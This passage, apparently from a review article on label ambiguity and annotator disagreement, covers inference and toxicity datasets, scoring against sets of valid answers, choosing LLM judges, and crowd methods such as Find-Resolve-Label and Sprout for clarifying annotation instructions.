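One premise is "John and Anna are married", with the hypothesis that they are not a couple. Of nine crowd workers, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise was that they were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it was that they were both married, seven chose neutral and two chose entailment. This is input ambiguity, because the workers understood the task but the original premise had two meanings.

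Across the ambiguous items, agreement on the labels (Fleiss's kappa) rose from 0.12 for the original sentences to 0.67 for the rewritten ones. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data, since AmbiEnt's linguists wrote each rewrite to suggest a particular label. The workers accepted 96.7% of the genuine rewrites as possible readings, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases made by machine translation. Their acceptance of the readings is therefore weaker evidence than their agreement on the labels.

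Liu and colleagues then asked models to produce the readings and labels themselves. An answer counted as correct if most workers accepted every reading and chose the same label for it as the model. GPT-4 answered 32% of 50 sampled items correctly, while the dataset's own rewrites passed a similar check about 90% of the time. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing both that the sentence might have either meaning and that each was the only possible meaning.

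The 32% figure may overstate GPT-4's performance. Models sometimes added the conclusion to the ambiguous sentence instead of clarifying its wording. Given a sentence about a man who "always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added that he follows his dreams in one version and that he does not in the other. These additions separate the two readings without identifying the phrase that caused the ambiguity.

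These scores are from 2023, and current models are much stronger. Later work has tested related skills. In Riedler and colleagues' study, the best small open model matched the majority label on more than 90% of the text items, though most of those items were labelled neutral. The models' uncertainty only weakly followed people's. *Knowing but Not Showing*, a 2026 study of ambiguous factual questions, found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises the concern that reasoning step by step may push a model towards one reading and suppress other valid ones.

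### Asking annotators for their reasons

A rewrite can show that two labels are both defensible, but some labels are simply mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a procedure for telling the two apart:

1. Four trained annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which gave 1,933 pairs of label and reason.
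2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. If at least one of them did, the label stayed as legitimate variation.

In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum. One chose entailment, and one chose contradiction, reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5. In the second round, the last two rejected their own reasons, so their labels counted as errors.

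The procedure removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels, about 15%. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 under a different rule, which kept a reason if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. Some increase was likely under either rule, because the procedure deletes labels that people reject. Much of the variation remained even after people had reconsidered their answers, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per item, and this is more informative than the increase in agreement.

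Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges the reason given for it. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction even though its writer had rejected it. But an annotator who misunderstands the task in the same way both times will approve their own mistake. Reading other people's reasons may also persuade an annotator to abandon a defensible view. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose the writer's own judgement as the stricter definition of error, but it catches slips better than it catches shared misunderstandings.

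They also tested whether errors could be found without the second self-check. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 rated most suspicious, 46 were errors. Counting the other annotators' approvals found 47, and random choice would have found about 15. Even vote counts from these four annotators predicted errors better than the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers. A few trained people who give reasons seem more useful for finding mistakes than a large crowd that only votes.

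### One definition or many labels

Researchers have argued since the task's early years about whether to remove the disagreement or record it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Annie Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 for a tighter definition, which would limit the use of world knowledge and separate what a sentence strictly implies from what it suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because software needs to draw the inferences people draw in practice. In his view, a rule that a nod never implies agreement would make the labels tidier but less useful.

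Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning and also conclude that, if people's natural inferences differ in stable ways, a model should predict the whole distribution of answers. How to handle the split can then depend on the application. Nie and colleagues also recommend scoring models against the distribution. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) urges researchers to model coexisting interpretations directly.

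*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that puts this into practice, with VariErr as one of its four datasets. One measure adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each label. For the parachute item, a model that predicts 60% entailment and 40% neutral is off by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while one that predicts 95% and 5% is off by 0.9. Both models would get the same score on ordinary accuracy. In a second part of the competition, systems predict each annotator's answer, which requires data that record who gave which label.

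The main objection to using label distributions is that the same distribution can have different causes. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a 60–40 split may mean everyone thinks an inference is fairly likely, or that people are confident about two different readings. Applications also often need a definite answer, such as whether a fact-checker should flag a claim, and collecting 100 labels per item is expensive. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to identify the readings and label each one, at least when the ambiguity is in the sentence.

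The two sides are partly talking about different items. When the guidelines don't specify whether two sentences describe the same scene, a label distribution mostly reflects people's guesses about the missing rule, and the task writer should supply a rule that suits the intended use. When a sentence has two meanings, a set of labels with a rewrite for each is more informative than percentages, and comes close to the valid response set that Guerdan and colleagues propose. Distributions are most useful when people share a reading but differ in judgement, such as over how strongly a nod suggests agreement. Toxicity labelling involves the same choice between applying one rule and recording many views.

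Votes alone are not enough to sort items this way, because a 50–50 split looks the same whatever caused it. Written reasons help, and collecting them in two rounds helps further. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the VariErr data, notes that the repeated judgements make it possible to estimate an item's difficulty separately from how individual annotators tend to answer. The annotation time is modest for a small test set, with each VariErr annotator spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

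## Toxicity ratings: scoring models when several answers are right

In toxicity labelling, annotators decide whether a comment is rude, hateful or otherwise harmful. Companies use the labels to train filters for online comments, and researchers use them to check what chatbots write. People disagree about what counts as toxic, so the task writer has to decide whether all annotators should apply the same standard. Even after that decision, some comments will have more than one defensible label.

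### One standard or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the two options prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one standard whether or not they agree with it, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own views.

A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. These policies can be very detailed. For example, the Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Descriptive labels suit research on how opinions differ. Researchers have used them to find that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic.

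To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but with different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
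| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, because one label was much more common than the other.

The control group's question mentioned criteria and came with a definition, yet its members agreed no more than the people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts their members disagreed on. A benchmark that defines toxicity in a sentence or two may therefore be collecting personal opinions, even if its creators believe they have set a standard. Detailed guidelines clearly raised agreement, though the experiment tested only one set.

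When annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are inadequate, and the task writer should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may reflect a real difference in beliefs or just a careless annotator. The labels don't show which, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the data is bad.

Descriptive annotation is expensive because it works like a survey and needs many people from the right population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which 641 annotators rated the toxicity of only 15 examples. Merging the labels by majority vote would discard the differences the survey was meant to record. Models trained on merged labels lose these differences too. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *SHALA-LLM* (2026) that training a small model on ChaosNLI's majority labels raised its accuracy from 60% to 70% but moved its predictions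 further from the spread of human answers.

Prescriptive annotation requires someone to choose the standard and write rules for applying it. The rules will never cover every post, since even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators have to use their own judgement on the remaining posts, and a single gold label again leaves out the other defensible answers.

### Scoring against all the valid answers

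Guerdan and colleagues worked out in 2024 how such items affect a model's score. They call an item indeterminate if it has more than one correct answer, like the question about the word "Cheesehead". The usual score is the probability that the model's answer matches the gold label:

usual score = P(model's answer = gold label)

They define true performance as the probability that the answer is in the valid response set:

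true score = P(model's answer ∈ valid response set)

If every gold label is a valid answer, the true score cannot be lower than the usual one, because every match still counts and some mismatches become correct. In a simulation, the usual score fell further below the true score as the share of indeterminate items grew. But if some gold labels are wrong, the usual score can also be too high, because a model gets credit for repeating the raters' mistakes.

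Listing the valid answers for every item takes a lot of work and is feasible only if the test items stay the same. Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to calculate limits on the true score from less information. The prevalence bound requires knowing only how many items are indeterminate, which the evaluator can estimate by examining a random sample. The partition bound requires knowing which items may be indeterminate.

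Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments as toxic or not toxic and matches the gold label on 780 of them, for a usual score of 78%. The evaluator estimates that 200 of the comments are indeterminate but doesn't know which. If the model matched the gold label on all 200, its 220 mismatches are all real errors and the true score is also 78%. If all 200 are among the mismatches, the true score is (780 + 200) / 1,000 = 98%. The prevalence bound is therefore 78% to 98%, which is too wide to be very useful.

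Now suppose the evaluator identifies the 200 comments and finds that 80 of them are mismatches. The other 140 mismatches are on clear comments and remain errors. If both labels are valid for all 200 comments, the true score is (780 + 80) / 1,000 = 86%. If the evaluator knows only that these comments may be indeterminate, some of the 80 could still be errors, so the partition bound is 78% to 86%.

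This calculation assumes that every gold label is valid. If the gold label were wrong for 40 of the 800 clear comments, the true score could be up to 4 points higher or lower than 86%. It also assumes that the count of 200 is exact, but a count estimated from a sample would have a margin of error. Finally, it assumes only two possible answers. If the model could also answer "very toxic", it might do so for a comment where only the other two labels are valid, so 86% would be an upper limit.

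Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items as indeterminate when agreement among raters falls below some threshold. This is easy but unreliable, because raters also disagree for other reasons and sometimes agree on an unclear item. In the example, if 30 of the 80 mismatches were on comments with only one right answer, the true score would be 83% instead of 86%.

### Excusing wrong answers

A model cannot fail a yes/no item for which both answers are valid, so such items raise its score without measuring its ability. In the example, a model that answered at random would score about 50% against the gold labels but 60% against the valid response sets, because either answer would count as correct for the 200 indeterminate comments.

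Evaluators can reduce this problem by also reporting the score on the clear items. The model in the example matched the gold label on 660 of the 800 clear comments, or 82.5%. This score includes no free points, but it leaves out the disputed comments, which the evaluator may care about most.

The valid response set also depends on which readings count as reasonable, and a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to accept more of them. It would help to decide which answers are valid before anyone sees the model's output, and to require a written reason for each, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for inference labels.

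Scoring each item separately can also hide inconsistency. A model might call a nickname harmless in one comment and a slur in an almost identical one. Both answers could be in the valid response set even though no single reading supports both.

The objection is stronger for a company enforcing a policy. If the policy bans a word in every context, the valid response set has only one answer, and a model that allows the word has made a mistake, however reasonable its reading would be elsewhere. Accepting several answers makes most sense when the evaluator has no good reason to prefer one reading, or wants to know whether different groups of people would find a model's answers acceptable.

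### Choosing an LLM judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs. To choose a judge, they usually have people rate a sample of outputs and pick the model whose ratings best match theirs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this method can select a poor judge when several ratings of the same output are correct.

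The problem comes from forced choice, in which each rater must select exactly one answer. Raters can instead select all the answers they consider reasonable. The table gives a made-up example with two comments and ten raters.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| What raters think | All ten find both labels reasonable | Eight accept only "not toxic", two accept only "toxic" |
| Forced choice | 8 "not toxic", 2 "toxic" | 8 "not toxic", 2 "toxic" |
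| Select all that apply | 10 "not toxic", 10 "toxic" | 8 "not toxic", 2 "toxic" |

The two comments get identical forced-choice results, and collecting more of them would not reveal the difference. But the difference matters to a website that removes a comment if more than half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, because it should remove comment A and keep comment B.

Forced choice can also make the worse judge score higher. Suppose one judge selects both labels for comment A when allowed to, as people do, but chooses "toxic" when it can give only one. A second judge selects only "not toxic" in both cases. Under forced choice, only the second judge matches the majority, so the usual check favours it, even though it would leave up a comment that the website wants to remove.

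With select-all ratings, an evaluator can compare the judge's ratings with the share of people who accept each label. One measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. For comment A, everyone accepts both labels, so the first judge's error is 0. The second judge's error is ((1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)²) / 2 = 0.5.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected with select-all ratings. In an example from the guide to the study's code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but the forced-choice check ranked it fourth.

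The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the study also uses select-all ratings to define the correct decisions. That choice is reasonable if those ratings record people's opinions more fully, as they do for comment A. Someone who wants a judge to reproduce people's single best answers would have less reason to switch to the new method.

One of the 11 tasks uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Each rater gave only one answer, so the data did not show which other answers they would have accepted. The researchers therefore assumed a probability, β, that someone who did not choose "toxic" would still have considered it reasonable, and repeated the analysis with different values. The choice of judge depended on β. In an early test with five models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to people's filtering decisions when β was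 0.2 or lower, while Mistral Small did when it was 0.3 or higher.

Evaluators don't have to collect all their ratings again to find out. According to Guerdan's guide, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to estimate the missing select-all ratings reasonably well. Selecting all reasonable answers may be easier than choosing one when there are two or three options, but could take longer when there are many. The guide calls for more research on this.

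The method also lets evaluators adjust how lenient to be by setting a threshold, τ, and classifying a comment as toxic only if more than that share of raters selected "toxic". A low threshold suits a children's website, where one plausible hostile reading might justify removing a comment, while a high one protects comments that only a few people would find toxic. No threshold helps much if raters select every option for most comments, because the ratings then barely distinguish one comment from another. Forced choice would only hide this uncertainty, as the guide notes, but a task writer who sees such ratings should probably make the instructions more specific before choosing a judge.

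### Separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement

More specific instructions will not help if the comment lacks context. In Chen and Zhang's Judgment Sieve procedure, each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of one score, on a scale with five already rated comments as reference points. The procedure uses these ratings to decide whether an item needs context or its raters need a common rule.

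The width of the ranges measures ambiguity, because an unsure rater accepts more scores. If the ranges are narrow but far apart, the raters are each fairly sure and disagree with one another. Chen and Zhang measure this by how much the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so they subtract the overlap expected from ranges placed at random:

agreement of rater i with rater j = (shared width / width of i's range) − width of j's range

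The whole scale has a width of 1. The disagreement score is each rater's total agreement with the others, averaged over all raters, with the sign reversed. If one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.6 to 0.8, the average width, which measures ambiguity, is 0.2. The ranges don't overlap, so agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and disagreement is 0.2. If both raters mark 0.2 to 0.8, they agree that the comment is hard to place. Ambiguity rises to 0.6, but the ranges overlap completely, so agreement is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and disagreement is −0.4.

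When ambiguity is high, the task writer adds context. When disagreement is high, new raters first rate the comment separately, then see each other's ranges and discuss them in an online chat. One comment they discussed was "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." They were asked to propose a general guideline for similar comments, which the task writer could add to the instructions, rather than agree on a score for this one. An item can receive both treatments.

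Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 short comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. As context, they showed raters the comment each one replied to. The reductions in ambiguity and disagreement for the most uncertain tenth each come from about five comments. Both measures would probably have fallen somewhat without any treatment, because items selected for an extreme score tend to be less extreme when measured again.

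Adding context to all 50 comments increased disagreement by 3.54%. People who learn what a comment was replying to may become more certain of different verdicts, much as photos in the inference task replaced old disagreements with new ones. This supports treating the two problems separately, but there is only weak evidence that doing so works better overall. The advantage appeared in a simulation that combined ratings already collected under each treatment, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers included the items that received no treatment.

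### Estimating how much error comes from the task

A task writer who uses a model as an annotator also needs to know whether the errors in its labels come from the model or from the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose estimating this with a second pair of human annotators. They tested this on four education tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. The method would work the same way for a toxicity scale.

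1. The researchers take a set of items with established gold labels and have the model label them.
2. Two people who did not help to create the gold labels independently label a sample, using the same instructions as the model. In the study, they labelled 40 items per task.
3. The researchers count how often the people and the model differ from the gold label by one category (a boundary error) and by two or more (a conceptual error).
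4. For each type of error, they use the human error rate to divide the model's error rate into a part due to the task and a part due to the model.

If people make a type of error at rate h and the model at rate m, the part due to the task is:

task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

The rest of m is the model's own error. For example, if people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model makes them on 30%, the task-driven part is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 12%, and the model's own error is the other 18%.

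GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in the model's own errors, while task-driven errors differed by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that task-driven error limits what better models and prompts can achieve.

However, part of this result follows from the formula. If the model in the example reduces its boundary errors from 30% to 25%, the task-driven part falls only from 12% to 11.1%, while the model's own part falls from 18% to 13.9%. The formula would give these numbers no matter which errors the model stopped making, because it uses only overall error rates and doesn't check whether people and the model went wrong on the same items. Comparing their errors item by item would be more convincing, though 40 items may be too few.

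The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors seems more useful. The annotators ranked the tasks by how blurred the categories felt, and the more blurred tasks also had more errors of the corresponding type. People rating the teachers' replies made mostly boundary errors, and adding 200 labelled examples for prompt optimisation substantially improved the model's accuracy. People classifying a tutor's moves in a maths dialogue made mostly conceptual errors, and better prompts helped very little. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary in the first case and rewriting the definitions in the second. The pattern is promising, but four tasks are too few to establish it as a rule.

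The method also relies on the gold labels being right. If their creators chose one of two reasonable readings, a person or model that chose the other counts as wrong. This error is "task-driven" only as long as the codebook stays the same. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so a task writer should try better guidelines before treating the remaining error as unavoidable.

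## Dog pictures: asking crowd workers to find gaps in the instructions

To improve guidelines, a task writer first has to learn where they are unclear. Teams with trained annotators usually do this by trying the guidelines out. At the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, annotators label a small batch, discuss the difficult cases, agree on how to label them, and update the guidelines before starting the next batch. This takes time and needs people who stay with the project. On a crowdsourcing platform, the task writer usually sees only the submitted labels and doesn't learn what confused the workers.

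Pradhan and colleagues designed a lighter procedure called Find-Resolve-Label, in which crowd workers look for unclear cases before labelling begins. They tested it on pictures, using it to clarify the written question "Is there a dog in this image?" Someone training a self-driving car may care only about live animals that the car should avoid, while an online shop may want to include toys.

### Searching for unclear cases

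The procedure has three stages:

1. Find: workers read the question and search Google Images for a picture whose correct label seems unclear. Each worker uploads a picture and adds a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog".
2. Resolve: the task writer looks through the pictures, selects the useful ones and marks each as a "yes" or a "no" with a click.
3. Label: software adds the selected pictures, their tags or both to the instructions, and workers label a sample of the data. If the labels are still poor, the task writer repeats the first two stages.

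The tag tells the task writer what the worker had in mind, and it gives later workers a name for a whole category.

In early trials, the request for ambiguous pictures was itself unclear. Some workers sent pictures that are puzzling in general, like the results of a search for "ambiguous image", instead of pictures that made the dog question hard to answer. The researchers then showed each worker an example, such as a toy dog, but some workers sent more toy dogs. The researchers fixed this by adding a note that asked for a different kind of problem, specific to this question. Because the method needs an example, a task writer who uses it must already know of at least one gap.

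The trials also turned up meanings the researchers had missed. One worker sent a photograph of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog". The researchers had thought of a toy dog only as a plaything, and learned while trying to understand the tag that the term also refers to small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers could later filter out bad examples to save the task writer effort, but this might well have removed the man and perhaps the Chihuahua.

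The researchers then compared two ways of running the search, with 15 workers in each. Nine of the 15 finds (60%) were plausible cases of ambiguity when workers searched alone, compared with 14 (93%) when each worker could see earlier workers' finds. The number of distinct problems rose from four to six, but the number likely to confuse real annotators rose only from four to five. Seeing earlier finds seems mainly to have helped workers understand what to look for.

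### Six versions of the question

To test whether the ambiguous examples workers had found improved labels, Pradhan and colleagues assembled 40 images in 11 categories, including ordinary dogs, small breeds, wolves and foxes, cartoons, robots, statues and aeroplanes. They wrote three questions, each with two intended meanings, which made six task variants. Workers saw the question with no examples, with randomly chosen examples, or with ambiguous examples from the first two stages, shown as images, tags or both. Nine workers judged each image under each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

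| Question | What counts as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous: images | Ambiguous: tags | Ambiguous: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Wolves and foxes | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Toys, statues, cartoons and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
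| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Average accuracy across the six variants was 72% with no examples, 78% with random examples and 86% with images of ambiguous cases. The choice of examples clearly mattered when the intended meaning was unusual, but it made little difference for children's toys, where most workers had guessed the meaning anyway and random examples did slightly better than ambiguous images.

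Tags led to higher accuracy than images in every variant, with an average of 89%. A worker who sees a picture of a dog statue marked "no" has to guess whether the rule covers only statues or all inanimate objects, much as AmbiBench's participants were unsure which feature mattered when they saw the duck in the canyon. The tag "inanimate objects" makes clear that the rule covers all of them. Adding an image to each tag lowered accuracy in four of the six variants, and Pradhan and colleagues suspect that some images represented their concepts poorly.

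The largest gain, from 47.8% to 81.8%, came when the question asked about fake dogs and the task writer wanted wolves and foxes. Most people would take a fake dog to be a toy or a statue, which would explain why about half of the labels were wrong without examples. But the final figure is weak evidence that workers learned to pick out wolves and foxes. The results by category suggest that only about three of the 40 images showed either animal, so a worker who answered "no" every time would have scored about 90%. Much of the improvement probably came from workers who stopped accepting toys and statues.

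The test also favoured the method. The researchers acted as the task writers, so the people choosing the examples already knew the image categories and the correct answers. They had also taken difficult test images from those the workers found, so the examples were likely to cover the same kinds of confusion as the test. In a real dataset, the difficult items may not resemble anything workers find online, especially if the data are private documents. Pradhan and colleagues ran no significance tests because their sample was small, and they describe the results as indicative. They also lost some of their data, which makes the findings harder to check.

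### Cases that no example covered

No task writer can rule on every unclear case, so it matters how workers handle cases the instructions don't cover. Pradhan and colleagues broke down the results by category for the variant in which dogs, wolves and foxes all counted as "yes". Its instructions included a robot dog marked "no" but no stuffed toy. Accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22.2% to between 88.9% and 100%, so workers evidently applied the robot dog ruling to stuffed toys too.

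In another group of ambiguous images that also had no example of its own, workers labelled 88.9% correctly when they had no examples at all, but only 75.6% to 82.2% when they had examples of any kind. By elimination, these images were the miscellaneous category, which included a hot dog and the word "dog" and for which the right answer was "no". Workers who thought the list of exclusions was complete might have accepted anything not on it.

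The drop is small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with five images with nine labels each. If so, correct labels fell from 40 out of 45 to between 34 and 37, which could be due to chance. But accuracy fell with all four kinds of examples, and there is separate evidence that examples narrow what people do.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowd workers wrote test items after reading instructions with examples. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' items. On average, the pattern appeared in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the items. In Quoref, a reading test about what names and pronouns refer to, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the workers' questions asked for a name with wording such as "What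 is the name".

Parmar and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such patterns are simply the natural way to ask about a subject. First, questions about the duration of events can take many forms, yet 87.6% of those in one benchmark used "how long", as did every example in its instructions. Second, when the researchers collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the dominant patterns became much less common. Showing workers more examples did not reliably reduce the patterns. In five benchmarks with relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

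This narrowing affected scores. On six of the benchmarks, a small version of Google's T5 model averaged an F1 score of about 53 on items with the pattern and 48 on the others, even after training on both kinds. For a larger version, the gap was only 1.4 points. On a seventh benchmark, a different model did slightly better on the items without the pattern. The gap may be even smaller for current models, but a benchmark in which most questions follow one pattern still tests only a narrow part of the skill it is meant to measure.

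The parallel with the dog pictures is loose, because Parmar's workers invented items and could copy an example's wording, whereas Pradhan's workers applied rulings to images they hadn't chosen. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. That should make written questions more varied, but annotators who saw different samples of rulings might apply different rules. For labelling, it seems safer to give everyone the same general tags and tell them the list is incomplete, although neither study tested such a warning.

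### Other ways to find the gaps

Earlier researchers had divided the work differently. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced a tool for one person who is still working out what a label should mean. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), workers explained their disagreements to one another. In *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018), workers were asked to suggest changes to the instructions, and in *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018), they could ask the task writer questions during a job.

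| Method | Who spots the gap | Who rules on it | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Labeling | The person labelling | The same person | During labelling | That person's time |
| Revolt | Workers who disagree | Task writer | After workers have labelled and grouped the items | Explanations for every disputed item |
| Sprout | Workers, on a trial sample | Task writer | Before the main job | Extra judgements on the sample, and rewriting |
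| WingIt | A worker who is unsure | Task writer, or the worker by guessing | During the job | Task writer on call, workers waiting |
| Find-Resolve-Label | Workers who search for examples | Task writer | Before labelling | A short search job and some clicks |

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Revolt and Sprout both treat disagreement between workers as a sign that the instructions may be unclear. Revolt uses no detailed guidelines. Workers label the items, and where they disagree, they give their reasons and read one another's. This produces groups of related items, and the task writer decides afterwards which groups count as "yes". The car company and the online shop could therefore use the same groups of dog pictures but count different ones as "yes", without paying for new labels.

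Chang and colleagues report that Revolt produced high-quality labels but cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing. The version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't. Bragg and colleagues object that Revolt becomes too expensive for large datasets, because workers have to explain and categorise every item still in dispute. They also note that Chang and colleagues' evaluation used simulated task writers.

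Sprout limits the expense by using a small sample to improve the instructions, which then apply to all the data:

1. Workers label the sample under the task writer's first draft, and software picks out items with low agreement.
2. A different group of workers decides whether each of these items really has more than one correct answer under the instructions.
3. A worker who thinks it does adds a rule to the instructions, for example one about toy birds. A worker who thinks the item is clear writes a test question from it and explains the answer.
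4. Software groups the suggestions and shows the most confusing categories first. The task writer then revises the instructions and chooses examples and test questions.
5. New workers must complete a short tutorial and pass the test before they start the main job.

The second step helps separate unclear instructions from carelessness. Sprout also treats an item as ambiguous when several workers call it clear but give opposite answers, since each may be sure of one reading of the instructions without noticing another.

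Bragg and colleagues tested Sprout with 11 students who acted as task writers. Each had 18 minutes to improve the question "Is this an image of a car?" and another 18 for a question about travel websites, using Sprout for one and a version of Structured Labeling for the other. Three workers had already commented on each of the 300 sample items per task, and each worker earned 5 cents per image or 7 cents per website. The comments cost $45 for the cars and $63 for the websites, before platform fees and the cost of the first labels.

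Most participants preferred Sprout, but the evidence that it produced better instructions is thin. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, scored the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they dealt with. For cars, one expert's scores averaged 4.0 with Sprout and 2.8 without it, and the other's averaged 3.2 and 2.0. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. For travel websites, the scores didn't differ. The study also didn't measure whether workers labelled more accurately under the new instructions. Each participant had their own idea of what should count as a car, so there were no gold labels to compare with.

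*Prototype Tasks*, by Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, describes a simpler version of the idea, in which workers try a few sample items and comment before the task writer launches the full job. This is quick, but as Manam and Quinn observe, workers can only report problems that occur in those samples. Worker feedback can also help with choosing the labels. In a study of the DynamicLabels tool, which Park (2024) describes, 16 people used crowd feedback to revise sets of labels, and it drew their attention to conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked.

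Disagreement is an unreliable sign of unclear instructions when most workers misread them the same way. In the variant where wolves and foxes counted as dogs, workers who saw random examples labelled only 14.8% of those animals correctly. Nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer, so a filter for low agreement could easily have missed the problem. In two of the six variants, accuracy on ambiguous images was about 42% with random examples, and Pradhan and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine workers still gave the wrong answer for some concepts. Asking workers to look for gaps in advance can catch a shared misreading if at least one of them thinks of the other meaning, as happened with the Chihuahua.

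The same problem limits how much a task writer gains by buying more labels. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which buying more labels raised accuracy more than spending the same amount on having workers justify and reconsider their answers. That is a good reason to prefer more labels when errors are random, but not when most workers make the same error.

### Who makes the ruling

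Workers can often tell that a question has several readings without knowing which one the task writer wants. To compare the two abilities, Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. In one task, workers had to find when the Harry Potter movie was released, but the instructions didn't specify which film, which country or how to write the date.

Workers in the comparison group could not ask questions. The others could post a question with their best guess at the answer or edit the instructions. Some then waited for the task writer, who promised to confirm or correct the guess within three minutes. The rest continued as if their guess were right. Workers earned 40 cents per task, plus 10 cents for a correct guess or 5 cents for a relevant but incorrect one.

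| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No way to ask | 39.2% |
| Question, no reply before continuing | 41.2% |
| Edit, no reply before continuing | 40.2% |
| Question, reply within three minutes | 62.7% |
| Edit, reply within three minutes | 63.7% |

Workers' questions helped only when the task writer answered them. Otherwise, workers' guesses became part of the instructions for later workers, and Manam and Quinn think the wrong guesses did about as much harm as the right ones did good. Some guesses were wrong for ordinary reasons, as when workers were asked for the price of a phone and those in the United States answered in dollars while those in India answered in rupees.

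Waiting for a reply added fairly little to the workers' time, with a median of 173 seconds per task when they waited and 136 when they didn't. But the task writer had to stay available to reply. In the experiment, Manam and Quinn did this themselves and always knew how to answer the workers' questions, yet more than a third of the final answers were wrong. Language models can automate the workers' role of spotting unclear cases, but a model that guesses the task writer's reply faces the same difficulty as WingIt's workers.

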